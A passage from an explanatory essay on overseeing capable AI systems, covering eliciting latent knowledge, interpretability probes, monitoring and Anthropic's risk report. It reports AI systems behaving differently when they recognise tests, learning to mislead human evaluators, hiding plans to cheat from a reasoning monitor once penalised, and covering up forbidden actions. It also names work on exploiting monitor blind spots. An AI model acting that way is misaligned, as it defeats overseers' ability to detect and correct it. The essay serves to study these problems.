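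With the Riemann proof it is harder to tell. The cut from 17 million lines to 300,000 could come from deleting waste or from finding better definitions, and the line count doesn't show which. Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, Claude may also lack the concept that would make the theorem easy to understand. It would then have reached a superhuman result by working through enormous detail, and would have no hidden insight to convey.

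Ten days is far too short to settle this. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, an older and weaker result about how primes are spread, in 1896, and Donald Newman found a proof of only a few pages in 1980. Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof", and regards finding the right one as the most valuable part of the process. AI may well speed up that search, but it also produces more first proofs that need better ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage, and they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible.

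Two weeks after the Riemann proof, OpenAI posted six more papers, dated 4 December, which argue that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. They describe a space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but can't be smoothly matched to one. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build report records that Lean accepted a proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

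## What overseers would need to understand, and how they could check it

A mathematician can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true, because a computer has checked the proof that Alpöge released in November 2026. Most decisions that people might hand to an AI system have no such check. For those decisions, how much of the system's reasoning an overseer has to understand depends on what else the overseer can find out, and this can vary from one judgement to the next within a single case.

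### Approving an AI-designed drug

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for people who have had a heart attack. It also uses hundreds of blood measurements to pick the patients it predicts will benefit, and nobody can see what those patients have in common.

To find out whether the drug helps the patients the system chooses, a regulator only needs to know which drug and which patients to test. A randomised trial then compares chosen patients who get the drug with chosen patients who get a placebo. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades on evidence of this kind, though they still disagree about how it works.

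When the system might choose the wrong patients, someone needs to be able to recognise the right ones without its help. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment and the system begins selecting different people, a doctor without this ability won't notice. The pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells next to fat could do this kind of check, though they couldn't say why the combination is dangerous.

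A trial reveals much less about patients unlike those in it. To judge whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, or with a medicine that nobody in the trial was taking, the regulator needs an explanation of what the drug does. The same is true of rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes no case of it is

*(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

so a trial without a single case can't confidently rule out a rate that would harm about 1,000 people in a million.

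The regulator also has to judge whether the trial measured the right thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. A trial that counted deaths instead found that the drugs were killing patients. By 1989, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo.

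Software changes divide up similarly. Tests show whether a program gives the right output, a reviewer can recognise a familiar security flaw, and only an explanation covers the inputs that nobody tried. Software that contains an AI agent has a further problem, because the agent, unlike a drug in a trial, might behave well only when it is being tested. A thousand clean tests would then be little evidence of what it will do afterwards.

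### Asking the system

The regulator could also ask the system whether these patients will live longer. The question contains no unfamiliar concepts, and the system may well have worked out the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how people could train a system to answer such questions truthfully.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake produces equally reassuring footage. The predictor must have represented the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly.

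Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the values that represent where the diamond is and converts them into an answer. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and answers with what a person watching it would believe.

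| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | Diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can use only cases like the top three, where the reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. Adding the perfect fake would give the simulator a higher score than the honest translator, because people would label the fake "yes". If thieves fooled the labellers in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the honest translator would match 990 labels and the simulator would match all 1,000.

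This problem is partly separate from conveying unfamiliar concepts. An overseer who got an honest "no" could reject the plan without learning how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues consider only such plain questions and think that truthful answers might be enough for safety. But unfamiliar concepts make the translator harder to find. The predictor may model atoms and have no neat equivalent of a diamond, or it may predict a society's future from principles that don't involve individual people. If a human concept is a natural latent, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that the predictor has the necessary information, but not that training will produce a reporter that uses it.

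### Attempts to find an honest reporter

One response is to improve the labels by having someone secretly plan a theft. The planner knows what happened even if everyone watching is fooled, so they can correctly label cases that observers would get wrong. These labels rule out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that reasons as well as the most careful person could. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

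AI assistants might teach the labellers such facts, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a network can learn to predict something more easily than anyone can learn to explain it. For example, training a system to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute than training one only to predict the shape. The labellers would then always lag behind the predictor.

Another response is to make training favour simple reporters. A human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. If the model takes a million lines of code and the dictionary takes 100,000, a preference for short programs will select the translator. However, as AI systems improve, the model of human reasoning stays the same size, while the dictionary grows because the systems' concepts move away from human ones. Once the dictionary reaches ten million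 lines, the same preference selects the simulator. This method would therefore fail for more advanced systems, where people need it most.

Researchers could also compare answers across cases. If a reporter mentions a clumsy theft but not an almost identical one that nobody could see, it is probably simulating a person. A more elaborate simulator could still give consistent answers, though, and Christiano and colleagues found no penalty that worked in every situation they could imagine.

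Researchers at the Alignment Research Center were looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it usually would. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. Early that year, the center paid $274,000 in prizes for 32 proposals, none of which solved the problem.

Other researchers have looked for honest answers in real language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. Their method gives a statement the probability *p⁺* and its negation the probability *p⁻*, and minimises

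*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. The method needs no labels, so it can't learn labellers' mistakes, and it identified true statements slightly better than asking the models did.

But many things besides truth satisfy the formula. A person who believes the diamond is in the vault also denies it is missing, so a human simulator's answers would score very well. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a random word, such as "banana" or "shed", to film reviews. The method often learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was favourable.

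Alex Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI had more success that year. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe trained on prompts without "Bob" could often read the right answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. On a standard measure of accuracy, it recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the truthful and untruthful settings, or 75 per cent when the questions were harder than those it was trained on. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output doesn't. However, the researchers knew all the answers, and the models' training gave them no incentive to hide anything from a probe.

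By 2026, practical work had moved towards getting models to describe themselves. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning (extra training on particular examples). Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into paragraphs, are another such tool. Researchers can check a self-report only if they have another way to find out what the model learned, so they still have little evidence about the fourth row of the table.

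### Models as teachers

Kim and colleagues think that people need to learn machines' concepts for themselves and that language models should teach those concepts, an approach they call *agentic interpretability*. Ordinarily, a researcher examines the inside of a passive network for patterns. Here, the model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what that person does and doesn't understand, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. The person gradually gets better at predicting the model's behavior.

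For example, they imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles that get harder as the player improves. By contrast, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts got the same lines of play whatever they had misunderstood, and they couldn't ask why a move was good.

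Kim and colleagues value understanding models for its own sake as well as for its uses, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind with each new model. But they accept that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model, and recommend other methods when the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. They also expect lessons to be hard to evaluate, because each conversation depends on the pupil's replies, so no two pupils get quite the same lesson, and because there may be nobody who can grade an answer about a concept that only the model has.

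No teaching experiment so far has used a teacher that might mislead its pupils. With AlphaZero and the retina and cancer networks, researchers rather than the models chose what the pupils saw. A conversational model with detailed information about its pupil can select examples that help, or examples that hide the cases where its concept leads to harm. A fair test would give some pupils lessons from a model instructed to mislead them and measure how many noticed.

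Kim and colleagues suggest a safeguard against deception that they compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Researchers would change a model's activations while it was explaining itself, and check whether its explanations fitted the changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent while researchers changed its activations. This would be a demanding test, but its value depends on whether researchers can interpret the activations without the model's help.

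They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and thought this gave people time to catch up. That time may be running out, since Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude and other AI systems had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

### Monitoring with partial understanding

Other researchers think useful oversight requires far less understanding. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose a specific safety problem, find a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest method first.

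Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate at which the model misbehaved in safety tests had suddenly fallen to 0 per cent, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations for one prompt that suggested a test (*t*) and one that suggested a real conversation (*r*). They then subtracted the difference from the activations *h* while the model was taking the safety tests:

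*h′ = h − c(t − r)*

where *c* sets the strength of the change. With this adjustment, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers understood very little of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5, but they had shown that the original result was misleading. Checking such a result is still tricky, because the adjustment might cause some bad behaviour itself.

In terms of the levels of conveyance, this required pointing to a concept inside the model and using the pointer. It worked because people already knew what a test was and could write two prompts that differed in that respect, but nobody can write such prompts for a concept that no human has.

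*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that, in the team's experience, sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large dictionary of patterns, did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. The autoencoders did well when researchers had no idea what was happening and needed hypotheses. Overseers who suspect an unfamiliar concept are in the second situation, so they may need the more elaborate tools even if most safety work doesn't.

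Nanda and colleagues also warn against trusting the measurable task too much. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would pass an easy test but miss a model that lies without writing such a thing. They don't rule out fuller understanding with more time, but they think an additional researcher will usually achieve more on nearer problems.

### Explanations that win approval

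Both teaching and monitoring are harder if training has made a system good at looking right. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a common kind of training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. The model answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

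Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, but training rewarded it according to what people believed, as it would in the diamond example. When checking was hard, what people believed differed from the truth. They would presumably have caught more of the errors with more time, but an overseer of a superhuman system will often have too little time as well.

The same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model whose reasoning was easy to check. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its working harder to follow. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it wrote wrong solutions to fool the verifier. As training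 went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones.

The more readable model achieved only about half of the accuracy improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. Developers competing on ability might be unwilling to accept that loss. The method also requires knowing which solutions are correct, which is easy in school mathematics but impossible for problems where only the machine can determine the answer.

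Both experiments used models that are now old, and later models raised a further problem. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model, acting as a monitor, could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and kept cheating. Training a system to give acceptable explanations can therefore destroy evidence an overseer would have had. Researchers have since turned to finding what monitors miss. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts written to exploit the blind spots of leading monitoring systems.

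### Systems well beyond human ability

Some researchers doubt that teaching or partial monitoring will work for systems that are far more capable than people. In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can't judge a powerful system's plan by inspecting it, because the plan's consequences depend on parts of the world that the system understands and people don't. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about finding a solution, but they also worry that any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems become able to, perhaps without much warning, so they insist on methods that work in the worst case.

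The strongest reason for doubt is that we can't tell from a method's success with weaker systems when it will stop working. A monitor that catches every bad plan from a system slightly better than people may catch none from a system that has learned how the monitor works. However, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku is correct, and an amateur could see the fault in the Go program KataGo once a machine had found it. This helps somewhat with a program that has to meet a precise specification, but less with a drug whose harms would appear after twenty years.

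These views conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues don't offer teaching as protection against a deceptive model, and Nanda calls interpretability "not a silver bullet". They disagree mostly about what researchers should do while models are still weak enough to study.

### How much one company could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of what overseers could establish in practice about whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers don't want. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm covertly, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across many situations. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to The Next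 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training are good. They call the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

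The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not a thorough investigation of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reason for agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because an argument that models are safe because they can't do much weakens as they become more capable, and it can't be made at all for a system that is superhuman at hiding its actions.

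Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much better access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that even the people allowed to read this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.
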